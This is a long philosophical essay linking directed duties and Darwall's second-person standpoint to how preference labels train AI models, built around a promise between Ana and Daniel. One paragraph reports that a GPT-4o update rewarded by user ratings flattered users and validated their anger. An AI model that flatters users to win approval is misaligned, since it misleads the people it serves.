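# Directed duties and the second-person standpoint in AI preference labels

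## Preference labels and the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone

A directed duty is a duty owed to a particular person. If Ana promises Daniel something, she owes it to Daniel, and if she breaks her word without good reason she wrongs him. Philosophers also call such duties bipolar, relational or directed obligations. Daniel, unlike his neighbours, can hold Ana to the promise or release her from it, and if she breaks it he can complain or forgive her. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's term "second-person standpoint" refers to the perspective people take when they make and acknowledge such claims on one another.

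A preference label is a recorded judgment that one reply from a language model is better than another reply to the same prompt. Companies that build AI assistants train their models on large numbers of these judgments. The person who makes the judgment, called an annotator, usually doesn't know anyone the conversation mentions. But people often ask assistants about promises, apologies and quarrels, so annotators judge replies about what one person owes another. Little published work connects preference labels to duties of this kind.

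Suppose Ana has promised Daniel that she will visit his parents on Saturday, but then hears of a concert that day and would rather go to it. She asks an AI assistant what to write to Daniel, and it produces two replies. One drafts a smooth, apologetic excuse about a sudden cold. The other suggests that she tell Daniel about the concert and ask him to release her from the promise. An annotator who knows none of these people reads both replies and marks one "better".

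### Making a label

The simplest preference record contains a prompt, two replies, and a mark for the reply that the annotator judged better. Cai and Li (2025) define preference data this way in *Users as Annotators*, with the mark as a 1 or a 0. The record for Ana's request would contain her message, the excuse, the suggestion to ask Daniel, and one digit.

Some projects ask annotators for more detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each rated the pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declared neither reply valid. Each also explained the judgment in a sentence or two. Annotators could search the internet to check facts but could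 not use language models.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual task as answering "which output is better", typically with little further guidance, and points out that the choice alone does not capture the reasons behind it. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness, and three annotators favour different replies because they rank accuracy, referral to a doctor and calming the patient in different orders. Annotators also choose the same reply for different reasons. One who likes Ana's excuse for its tact and another who likes it because it is short will record the same label.

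### From labels to a trained model

Developers start from a model trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Such a model is not yet a very good assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the right name, then continues with loosely connected fragments of web text. After further training, a comparable model answers in two sentences and stops.

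Part of that further training uses preference labels. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which also distinguishes three roles annotators might play, divides the method into four steps. Annotators compare replies. Developers aggregate the comparisons if several people judged the same pair. They then fit a reward model, which gives any reply a single score, and use those scores to fine-tune the language model.

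Aggregation can already remove evidence of disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores for each pair, discarded the pair if even those three differed by more than two points, and averaged and rounded the rest. Suppose five annotators had compared Ana's two replies, with the suggestion to ask Daniel shown first and the excuse second, and had given scores of −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3. The three closest scores are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall score is 3, meaning that the excuse is much better. This score does not reflect the judgments of the two annotators who preferred the other reply as strongly as the scale allowed. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with wide disagreement on the grounds that the task was probably too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important. That is sensible for getting a clean signal about coding answers, but less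 obviously so when annotators disagree about how to treat Daniel.

Developers often discard the strength of a preference too. Lambert notes that even where annotators used an eight-point scale, developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

For the reward model itself, the standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

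P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, Ana's message, y₁ is the suggestion to ask Daniel, and y₂ is the excuse. The reward model gives these replies the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂). The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ for this prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, their difference is 0 and the probability is one half. If y₁ scores one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, the probability is about 0.95.

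Nobody observes the scores directly. Developers usually take a language model, add a final layer that produces one number, and train it to fit the labels. For each pair they compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the annotator's choice one point above the other reply, and about 1.31 if it scores the choice one point below, in which case the correction is larger.

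The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The comparisons therefore don't set a score below which a reply counts as wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen reply is only the better of those on offer, and that both may be incorrect. If the assistant had offered Ana two different lies, the annotator could still have marked one as "better".

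During fine-tuning, which comes next, the language model generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies that score well. A second term in the calculation penalises the language model for drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text very unlike its training data.

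That one score has to stand for everything an annotator cared about. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, the score represents whatever aspects of the reply the annotator was using, and the reward model is a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. It remains a proxy even with more annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on which comparisons the developers sampled and how they combined them.

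### Other methods and other raters

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Each step makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score of a reply is now β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant that controls how far the two models may diverge. DPO requires much less engineering, but it works from the same pairs and choices, so it cannot use anything about Daniel that the annotator's choice left out.

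A larger change is that AI models now do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two replies and a written principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Developers also have models grade each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt.

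Developers still use human annotators, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. According to Lambert, it is not public how much of the training data for leading models comes from people and how much from AI. Developers often need neither for mathematics and some programming tasks, because a program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues stress that human feedback remains important for tasks without such a check, such as writing an engaging story. Writing a message to Daniel is surely another such task.

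Users also supply judgments, since ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies side by side and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li regard users as the best judges of answers to their own questions, but worry that many click carelessly. They therefore take the two replies from models of different strength and estimate each user's attentiveness, on a scale of 0 to 1, from how often they pick the stronger model's reply. A user at 0 chooses at random, while a perfect annotator, at 1, chooses in the same proportions as people in general would.

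Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a simpler signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added these ratings as an extra reward signal, alongside several other changes. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In the Saturday visit case, the user is Ana, who would like to be at the concert.

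### "That was wrong" and "you wronged me"

People say "that was wrong" about all sorts of acts, including some that are done to nobody in particular. If a man fells a four-hundred-year-old oak on his own land for fun, many would say he did something wrong, though it is hard to name anyone he should apologise to. "You wronged me" is a narrower complaint that one person makes to another, and it means "you owed me something and failed to give it." If Ana sends the excuse, anyone who hears the story can say that it was wrong of her, and Daniel can also say that she wronged him.

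Daniel's parents might be more disappointed than he is. They benefit if Ana keeps her promise, but she made it to him. Whether they also have a complaint of their own depends on what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another, which philosophers disagree about.

An annotator who preferred the reply that suggests asking Daniel may have thought that Daniel is entitled to decide whether Ana may skip the visit. The annotator may instead have disliked lies, expected Ana to be caught when someone posted a photograph of the concert, or found the excuse clumsily written. Only the first reason concerns what Ana owes Daniel. An annotator who preferred the excuse might also have had Daniel in mind, wanting to spare his feelings without considering what Ana owed him.

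A written explanation could show which reason the annotator had, if the annotator thought to mention it. But the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the explanation, or for the name of anyone a reply would wrong. Daniel's name is still in the data, because Ana's message includes it and the reward model takes the whole message as input along with the reply. After enough labels on similar cases, the reward model might well give higher scores to replies that leave the decision to the person who received the promise, and a model trained on those scores might treat people like Daniel rather well.

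That would be a welcome result, but it could occur even if every annotator had thought only about honesty, or about how likely Ana was to be found out. It therefore leaves open whether a stranger to Ana and Daniel who marks one of the two replies "better" records who would be wronged.

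## What makes a duty owed to one person rather than another

It helps to know what makes Daniel the person Ana would wrong before asking whether a label records that she would wrong him. The visit alone doesn't explain this, since Ana would spend Saturday with his parents, who would enjoy the company, and Daniel might be in another city.

*Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging* (Roth, 2020) uses an example that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published in 1955. Someone promises a man that they will look in on his elderly parents. Roth adds that the visit was to be a surprise, so the parents weren't counting on it. If the visitor never turns up, the parents languish and the son is mildly annoyed. Roth holds that the visitor still wrongs the son, to whom the duty is owed, and not the parents, who are beneficiaries and lose more than he does.

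A directed duty therefore has three elements: someone who owes, something to be done, and someone to whom it is owed. If X has a directed duty to Y to do A, X wrongs Y by failing to do A without excuse. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, contrasts this with moral obligation "period", the plain kind of duty that the man with the old oak might violate. He thinks violating a directed moral duty is also wrong in this plain sense, other things being equal, but that a plain duty can exist without a directed one.

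### Two kinds of judgment

Thompson's *What is it to Wrong Someone?* distinguishes two families of moral judgment by their form. The first is about a single agent, such as "X did wrong in doing A" and "X has a duty to do A". The second joins two agents, such as "X wronged Y by doing A", "X has a duty to Y to do A" and "Y has a right against X that X do A". Thompson compares the two agents in these judgments to the poles of an electrical apparatus, with a current passing between them.

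A judgment can name two people without being of the two-place kind. Thompson imagines lying to someone who is prying unjustly into his affairs. He might be ashamed and think "I did wrong in that I lied to you", but he doesn't think he wronged the person who pried. "You" appears only in the description of what he did, and the hearer is "the occasion, not the victim" of his lapse. Similarly, an annotator who objects that Ana "shouldn't lie to Daniel" may mean that lying is shabby and Daniel is merely the person she lied to, or that Daniel was entitled to better from her.

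A moral theory can also fail to explain why a duty is owed to a particular person. Thompson reports that A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected to John Rawls's account of promising on these grounds. Rawls argued that people who accept the benefits of a fair practice must do what the practice requires. On that account, everyone who takes part in the practice of promising can charge Ana with breaking its rules, and Daniel has no further complaint against her. The account explains why she should go, but not why she owes it to Daniel. Thompson thinks Rawls could have fixed this by distinguishing practices that bind people to one another from those, like recycling, that bind them to produce a public good.

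The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld held that a duty to someone and that person's claim are a single relation. In his example, quoted in Gilbert's *Rights and Demands* (2025), X's right that Y stay off X's land is equivalent to Y's duty toward X to stay off it. Matthew Kramer compares the relation to a slope, which goes up or down depending on where one stands. So "Ana has a duty to Daniel to visit his parents" and "Daniel has a claim against Ana that she visit them" state the same fact.

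Not everyone accepts the equivalence between owing someone a duty and that person having a claim. Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, mentions philosophers who think a teacher can owe a former student a letter of recommendation even though the student has no claim to it. Gilbert points out that even if Hohfeld was right, his thesis doesn't explain what either the duty or the claim consists in. Saying that Daniel has a claim to the visit does little to explain why Ana owes it to him.

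May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, calls this the direction problem and concludes that the theories based on control, demands and interests all face serious difficulties. Some of these difficulties come from treating different questions as one. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, separates three questions: why a duty is owed to one person rather than another, what difference that makes to how people may properly act, and what a community would lose by ignoring it. An account can answer one of these questions well and another badly.

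### Interests

One natural view is that people owe a duty to whoever it is meant to protect. The usual source is Raz's *The Nature of Rights* (1988), which says that a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Hedahl turns this into an account of whom a duty is owed to, on which B owes it to A to do something if and only if A has a particularly strong interest that grounds B's duty.

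The account works well for those who can't speak up for themselves. Hedahl says that if kicking a cat is wrong because of the cat's pain, then people owe it to the cat not to kick it. Readers who doubt that anyone owes anything to cats can substitute an infant.

Daniel's parents pose a problem for the account because they have more to gain from the visit than he does, and their gain seems to be the whole point of it. A defender can answer that the account concerns the interest that grounds the duty, which need not be the largest interest at stake. Ana is bound by Daniel's interest in being able to rely on her word. That seems right, but it means one must already know which interest grounds the duty, and one can't learn this by comparing the size of the interests.

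Hedahl develops the point with a chain of promises. Suppose he has promised his couch to Lauren, and Lauren has promised to give Greg her old one if she gets a replacement. Greg has no couch and may need one far more than Lauren does. If Hedahl keeps his couch, much of the harm falls on Greg, so an interest account seems to imply that Hedahl owes the couch to Greg as well, even though he promised Greg nothing. Hedahl doesn't present this objection as decisive, and an interest theorist could say that Greg's need grounds only Lauren's promise. But that answer again relies on knowing who promised what to whom.

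Kramer defends a more cautious version, which *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* quotes. On this version, someone can hold a legal right only if the matching duty protects something typically beneficial for a being of that kind, but meeting this condition isn't enough to establish the right. This avoids many counterexamples, but it doesn't distinguish Daniel from his parents. Both meet the condition, since a visit from a friend is typically good for elderly people and a kept promise is typically good for the person it was made to.

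### Control

Daniel can release Ana from her promise to him, but his parents can't, even though they can refuse to open the door on Saturday. According to the will account, Ana owes the duty to Daniel because he has this power. Hedahl lists the three powers that Hart thought make up a claim: to waive the duty or leave it standing, to enforce it or not after a breach, and to waive compensation. Bowen (2021), in *Addressing the Addressive Theory of Rights*, gives the simplest formulation, that Ann owes it to Ben to meet him if and only if, and because, Ben has the power to waive her duty.

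The view that a duty is owed to whoever can waive it fits promises very well. It has trouble with infants, because a baby can't waive anything, yet most people think that someone who hits a baby wrongs it. Hart was willing to accept that babies have no rights. According to course notes from Pomona College, he objected to the rival benefit theory partly because babies and animals can benefit from duties without, in his view, having rights.

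Competent adults raise a similar difficulty, since there are some duties they cannot waive. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of the duty not to enslave someone, which holds whatever that person says. A will theorist could reply that this duty is owed to nobody in particular. But Jonker argues that it would be odd if a man wronged a woman by breaking a minor promise to her but did not wrong her by enslaving her.

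Someone other than the person owed a duty can also have the power to waive it. Jonker's *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty* develops an example of Gilbert's in which Jane promises Diana to look after little Timmy unless Timmy says she needn't. Timmy can excuse Jane from staying, but Jane made the promise to Diana. A will theorist can reply that Diana has a more basic power, because only she can cancel the whole arrangement. Jonker grants the difference but asks why Diana has that power. The obvious answer is that Jane owes the promise to her, which is what the will account was supposed to explain.

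Jonker, citing May, calls this circularity the antecedence objection and considers it a deeper problem for the will account than the case of infants. People have powers such as waiving a duty because the duty is owed to them, so those powers can't explain why it is owed to them.

Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid theory is an attempt to save the will theory by also appealing to interests. In its simplest version, as Jonker states it, a duty is owed to someone who either can waive it or can't waive it because lacking that power is better for them on balance. This covers infants and people at risk of enslavement. But in ordinary cases like Ana's promise, the hybrid theory is the same as the will theory, so it has the same circularity.

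### Demands

Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) starts from the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim the money. Similarly, a neighbour can say that Ana ought to visit, while Daniel can demand the visit as something due to him.

Gilbert understands a duty to someone as equivalent to that person's standing to demand the action. She argues that most theorists assume a directed duty is a plain duty plus some extra ingredient, and then disagree about the ingredient. She rejects that assumption. Her account fits agreements and promises, but it fits duties to strangers less well. Someone who burns down a stranger's house surely wrongs the owner, yet according to Jonker, Gilbert traces the standing to demand to joint commitments and concedes that there are no moral demand-rights against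 strangers.

Another difficulty is that people who aren't owed a duty can also demand that it be kept. Jonker imagines having coffee with a friend, remembering a promise to help Stephanie move house, and deciding to stay and talk. The friend can say that Jonker should go. Darwall answers that the person owed has an individual authority that the friend lacks, but Hedahl and Jonker both doubt that this does more than name the difference.

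de Kenessey, in *Distinguishing Directed Obligation*, suggests a more modest use for demands. Smoke is a poor definition of fire but a good way to find one. In the same way, the standing to make a personal demand can show to whom a duty is owed without being what the duty consists in. If someone stamps on a stranger's sand castle, bystanders may shout at the culprit, but the builder resents it as a wrong done to the builder. For an annotator, who needs to find the person owed and has no need of a definition, this may be enough.

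### Repair

On Jonker's repair account, the person owed a duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress after a breach, and can forgive without waiting for anyone else to do so. If Ana breaches her duty to Daniel by going to the concert, she should apologise to him.

Jonker's apology test covers the duties that the will account had trouble explaining. Nobody can waive the duty others have not to enslave them, but a repentant enslaver owes an apology to the person enslaved rather than to humanity at large. The test also covers infants, though less easily. Someone who wrongs a small child may apologise to the mother, but still owes the child an apology once the child has grown up. The dead can't receive an apology, but Jonker says that they remain the people to whom the wrongdoer would have had to apologise.

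It is harder to say what is owed to third parties harmed by a broken promise. Jonker considers a case in which someone breaks a promise to help Stephanie move, and a friend who steps in hurts her own back. The person who broke the promise needn't pay for the friend's physical therapy, because the injury is too remote. But Jonker argues that when a harm to a third party is serious and foreseeable enough to call for an apology, it also grounds a separate duty to that person.

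If Ana told Daniel's parents to expect her and they have cooked lunch, she owes them an apology of their own. If the visit was a surprise but she knows that they see almost nobody, the answer is less clear. They might have a complaint on Jonker's reasoning, but not on Roth's verdict. In either case the repair account needs a further principle to determine whose losses count, and it doesn't aim to supply one. It describes what difference a duty's direction makes, but doesn't explain why Ana owes her duty to Daniel.

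### The interests of a role

Jonker draws the further principle from Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose a principle let people break promises whenever they like. Anyone who receives promises could object that it would deprive them of assurance, while anyone who makes promises could object that a stricter principle would burden them. If the objection about assurance is stronger, there is a duty to keep promises. Jonker adds that the duty is owed to whoever is in the position whose interest outweighs the other.

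The interest is "generic", meaning one that is reasonable, and reasonably foreseeable, for someone in that position to take. It needn't match what the person actually cares about. For example, a diary's owner has a generic interest in others not reading it, even if it only describes the weather.

Jonker's account therefore handles a case that defeats a simple interest account. A mother promises her daughter a sewing machine that the daughter doesn't want. The mother still owes it to her, because people who receive promises can reasonably care whether others keep them. Now suppose Jane promises Diana that she will come, and Timmy badly wants her to. Jane doesn't owe it to Timmy to come, because third parties don't generally have such an interest in promises made to others, and promisors often couldn't know about it.

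Ana, however, knows about the parents' interest, since the promise was to visit them. Jonker can reply that only the general position of a third party to a promise counts. But the parents' position could also be described more narrowly, as that of elderly people whom someone has promised to visit, and people in that position can foreseeably care a good deal. The result depends on how finely the roles are described, and Jonker admits to having no complete account of what makes one generic interest dominate another.

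### Are there only duties?

A sceptic might say that Ana has a duty to keep her promise, that the duty concerns Daniel, and that nothing more needs explaining. Jonker describes a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and regards talk of "owing it to Daniel" as at best a convenient way of getting people to behave well.

Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, can keep much more of ordinary morality. As Darwall explains, they would probably agree that the most useful rules of promising let the person who receives a promise insist on it, waive it or complain about a breach. They would also say that breaking those rules is wrong. But they hold that people have only plain duties to follow the rules, even though the rules are about what one person owes another.

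One reply starts from Feinberg's Nowheresville, an imagined world full of benevolence and sympathy in which hardly anyone has rights. Darwall develops the thought with the example of treading on people's feet. In such a world, it might be wrong to tread on someone who minds, but that person's wishes would be just another fact to consider, and nobody would have the authority to give permission.

This argument works against a sceptic who does without directed rules. It is much less effective against a rule consequentialist, whose rules can include permission, complaint and apology, and can assign each to the right person. The two sides still disagree about why those rules bind. Darwall sets the rule consequentialist's view aside more than he refutes it, by taking as his topic directed duties that don't reduce to plain ones.

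A duty's resistance to trade-offs is not enough to show that it is owed to a particular person, because a duty owed to nobody could be just as strict. Thompson observes that it would be wrong to kill a woman named Sylvia even to save several other people from murder, and takes this as a sign of something that holds between her and her would-be killer. But Jonker notes that a duty not to cut down redwoods for fun would also exclude competing reasons, though it is owed to nobody.

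### What an annotator would have to notice

These accounts have implications for annotators, though none of the philosophers was writing about them. Suppose the assistant had offered Ana a third reply, suggesting that she ring Daniel's parents to ask whether another weekend would suit them, and not bother Daniel with it. An annotator who thinks only about who would enjoy the visit could find this the most considerate of the three.

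On the interest account, Ana owes the duty to the person whose interest is the reason she is bound, so the annotator would have to identify that person and not just whoever gains most. On the will account, she owes it to whoever can release her from it, but in the third reply she asks the wrong people to do so. On the demand account, she owes it to whoever could say "you owe me this" and not merely "you ought to go".

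The repair account concerns who should receive an apology, and for what, if Ana misses the visit. The excuse about a cold already includes an apology to Daniel, but only for being ill. An annotator who notices only that the message is apologetic and addressed to Daniel would miss that it doesn't acknowledge breaching a duty owed to him.

On Jonker's contractualist account, the annotator needs to identify the roles but doesn't need to know whether Daniel cares about the visit. A rule consequentialist would look for much the same facts, since the rules of promising also refer to who made the promise and who received it. The simpler sceptic would look at the likely results for everyone and find no duty owed to one person rather than another.

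Most of the accounts require the annotator to know who received a promise. Ana identifies the recipient in her message. If she had written only "I said I'd visit Daniel's parents on Saturday", an annotator could not have told whether she had promised Daniel, his parents or all three, and so would not have known whether calling the parents meant asking the people she owed or going around Daniel.

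## The authority of the wronged person and the authority of everyone else

Even an annotator who knows that Ana made her promise to Daniel can't release her from it. But the annotator can disapprove if she breaks it, and so can anyone else who hears the story. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) and later essays, Darwall develops a theory meant to explain both facts. He starts with moral obligation in general, including duties owed to nobody in particular.

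### From obligation to authority

Darwall starts from the view, which he takes from John Stuart Mill and others, that an act is wrong if and only if someone who did it without an excuse would deserve blame. Morality can therefore recommend an act without requiring it. Darwall illustrates this in *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* with a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Someone on the way to keep a promise meets an accident victim who will die without a donated kidney. Giving a kidney would be morally better than refusing, but nobody could reasonably demand it, so a person who refuses does nothing wrong.

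His account of blame comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson described "reactive attitudes", which people have towards someone they regard as a participant in human relationships and not as an object to be managed. People feel resentment at how someone has treated them, indignation at how someone has treated others, and guilt at their own conduct. Strawson regarded indignation as a "vicarious" counterpart of resentment, according to the Open University's guide to the essay.

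On Strawson's view, to have a reactive attitude towards someone is to hold that person to a demand. Contempt and disgust are different, because one can feel them towards Ana without wanting anything from her. Blame has what Darwall calls "an implicit RSVP", because to blame Ana is to call on her to acknowledge what she did.

Macnamara compares this account of blame with two rivals. George Sher holds that blame consists of dispositions that arise from believing that someone acted badly and wishing they hadn't. Scanlon holds that to blame people is to change how one relates to them because they have impaired the relationship. Neither account obviously involves a demand, so if either is right, Darwall's argument has a problem at this step.

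If blame makes a demand, Darwall thinks it also presupposes the authority to make that demand. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The order itself gives the private a reason to do them, rather than informing him that push-ups are worth doing. But it gives him that reason only if the sergeant has authority over him, which a sergeant in the enemy's army would not. Darwall calls a reason that depends on someone's authority in this way a second-personal reason.

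Moral cases can involve several kinds of reason at once. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, lists three that a man might have for taking his foot off someone else's. Two are that the pain is bad and that people shouldn't stand on each other's feet. The third, and the only second-personal one, is that the owner of the foot is entitled to demand that he move.

If Ana does wrong without an excuse, it is fitting for anyone to blame her. Blaming her means addressing a demand to her, and a legitimate demand requires authority. So everyone must have some authority to demand that Ana do what morality requires.

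A duty doesn't require anyone to voice the demand. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, stress that on Darwall's view it is wrong to step on someone's foot even if the victim never protests. Stern makes the same point about slave owners, who had an obligation not to own slaves whatever their societies actually demanded. The duty depends on what people could legitimately demand, so Ana has hers whether or not Daniel complains.

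### "Second person" does not mean "second party"

Darwall holds that people other than Ana and Daniel can take up the second-person standpoint, and he warns against reading the theory's name to mean otherwise. A friend who is indignant with Ana on Daniel's behalf is a third party to the promise, but still addresses a demand to her, at least in thought. When Ana feels guilty, she addresses a demand to herself. These attitudes are all second-personal because they have an addressee.

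Darwall writes that if an act is blameworthy, blame is as fitting from someone who reads about it in a newspaper as from the victim or the offender. Resentment belongs to the victim, but other people can judge whether it is warranted by asking how it would be fitting to feel in the victim's place. His theory therefore does not support the claim that only the parties can assess a wronging, although outsiders may often know too little to assess it well.

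### Individual and representative authority

Unlike everyone else, Daniel has individual authority, because he is the particular person Ana owes. This authority gives him the standing to insist, release, complain and forgive, and it is discretionary, so he may also do none of these things. When he releases Ana, he uses what philosophers call a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating with them.

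Representative authority is the authority to hold people accountable for wrongdoing through attitudes such as blame and indignation. Everyone has it as a member of the moral community, including Daniel and Ana herself. It isn't discretionary, because nobody gets to decide whether Ana's conduct deserves blame. Her conduct would still be wrong even if Daniel's neighbours said they didn't mind it.

Even this shared authority has limits. Darwall points out that a person may be entitled to an attitude of blame without being entitled to express it by confronting the wrongdoer. He also allows that hypocrites may lose their standing to blame others for what they do themselves. Complaint is always an act directed at another person, so people can blame themselves but can't lodge a complaint with themselves.

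*Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (Darwall and Darwall, 2011) compares the two kinds of authority with two branches of law. Suppose a builder breaks a contract with a homeowner. She decides whether to sue, and if she chooses not to, the state and her neighbours generally can't sue for her. If the builder attacks her with a hammer, prosecutors acting for "the people" can bring charges whether or not she wants them to. She can also sue him for her injuries, so a single act can lead to both kinds of case.

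Darwall and Darwall argue that the plaintiff in a civil suit requires the defendant to answer to her as an equal. They resist the idea that the suit is licensed revenge because they think retaliation is incompatible with that kind of respect. Criminal law is a looser match for Darwall's theory, on which everyone may blame a wrongdoer, because ordinary citizens can't prosecute crimes on their own.

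Darwall also argues that individual authority can't exist without representative authority. Suppose Daniel complains that Ana broke her promise. To take the complaint seriously, she has to accept that his resentment is warranted, not merely let him vent. Accepting this means feeling guilty, and Darwall thinks guilt involves blaming herself from a standpoint anyone could share. So she can't fully accept that she wronged Daniel while denying that she did wrong.

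He adds an argument from conflicting duties. Suppose Ana has also promised to help her friend Mia move house on Saturday. She owes something to both Daniel and Mia, and must decide which promise is weightier. That weight isn't owed to either of them. So even if every moral duty were a directed duty, Ana would still need the idea of what she is obligated to do all things considered, and that idea isn't about one person in particular.

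### Wishes as facts and wishes as authority

In Nowheresville, Feinberg's benevolent world without rights, Daniel couldn't excuse Ana from the visit. If he didn't mind her missing it, that would just be one more fact for her to weigh, along with the price of the concert ticket.

Does a preference label treat Daniel's wishes in the same way? Suppose Ana tells the assistant that Daniel probably wouldn't mind if she missed the visit. In another version of her message, she says she rang him and he told her to go to the concert. To people in Nowheresville, the two messages would differ only in how much she knows about his wishes. In ordinary morality, Ana still has her duty if she is only guessing that Daniel wouldn't mind, but he releases her from it when he tells her to go.

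An annotator who understands promises could prefer a reply that says "enjoy the concert" only in the version with the phone call. So annotators using this labelling format don't have to treat Daniel's wishes as mere facts. But an annotator from Nowheresville could produce the same labels only because a phone call is better evidence than a guess.

The two ways of thinking lead to different answers in a harder case. Daniel tells Ana to go to the concert, and means it, but she can hear that he would much prefer her to visit his parents. His wishes favour the visit if they are only facts to weigh, but if he has authority over the promise, she is free to go. A label for this case would be more informative, though not conclusive, because an annotator who accepted that Daniel had released her might still think it kinder to visit.

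### Wallace's objection

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks Darwall has the order of explanation backwards, because claims come first and the authority to complain follows from them. In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), Wallace argues that all moral obligations are owed to someone, who has a matching claim. Promises are his model, but he doesn't think every duty arises from an agreement. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight The Moral Nexus* (Blog of the APA, 2019), he writes that obligations and claims of the same kind can link us to anyone whose interests our actions might affect.

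His objection to Darwall starts with the sergeant's order, which creates a reason that didn't exist before. The sergeant's authority explains how. Blame is different, because people blame someone for violating a duty that already existed. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a similar tension between Darwall's claim that second-personal address gives people reasons they would otherwise lack and his claim that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way.

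Wallace then considers his own indignation at how Robert Mugabe treated dissidents in Zimbabwe. He assumes that Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but this reason doesn't come from any authority Wallace has. If anyone's authority is at issue, it is the dissidents', who have a privileged position to complain. Wallace therefore suggests that second-personal authority belongs in relations between people who owe duties and the people they owe them to, and that an outsider can be indignant without it.

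Darwall concedes that only the dissidents have individual authority over Mugabe, and that nobody creates a moral duty by blaming someone for violating it. The two also agree that indignant people hold their target to a demand, and Darwall bases his reply on this point. Without any authority to make the demand, he argues, outsiders could only inform Mugabe of a standard, which wouldn't hold him to anything, or pressure him with no claim to legitimacy. He concludes that outsiders must have representative authority. When they blame Mugabe, they join in a demand that the moral community already makes of everyone.

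There may be other options. Wallace could say that outsiders hold Mugabe to the dissidents' claims by taking the dissidents' side. That is more than giving him information, and it isn't mere force, since the claims are legitimate. Darwall could ask what entitles outsiders to take sides, and the answer might amount to representative authority. The two philosophers largely agree that an outsider can fittingly be indignant but has none of the victim's discretion.

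They disagree more about what explains obligation. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, defends Darwall against the charge that he makes duties depend on what people actually demand. People clearly have a duty not to enslave others even if no one demands it. Schaab replies that duties depend on what people can legitimately demand, and that standards internal to the practice of making demands determine what is legitimate.

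Schaab also argues that Wallace can't explain why violating an obligation makes people accountable. If claims are simply moral facts, someone who ignores one has made a mistake about those facts. Others could correct the mistake as an adviser might, but it is harder to see why they could hold that person accountable. Feinberg's view that to have a claim is to be in a position to claim would help, but Wallace can't adopt it, because he thinks people are in that position only because they already have the claim.

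Darwall has a similar difficulty with the moral community, which is supposed to make demands of everyone. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares two uses of "we". Strangers separately caught in the same snowstorm can say "we are in a snowstorm" without forming a group that could demand anything, whereas two people playing patty-cake, a clapping game, do form such a group. The moral community is an ideal, and the reviewer doubts that an ideal can demand things as the players can. If "the moral community demands it" only means that a norm is valid, then holding people accountable is just measuring their conduct against norms, which alien anthropologists could do for fun without taking up the second-person standpoint.

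### Too little about Daniel, or too much about authority

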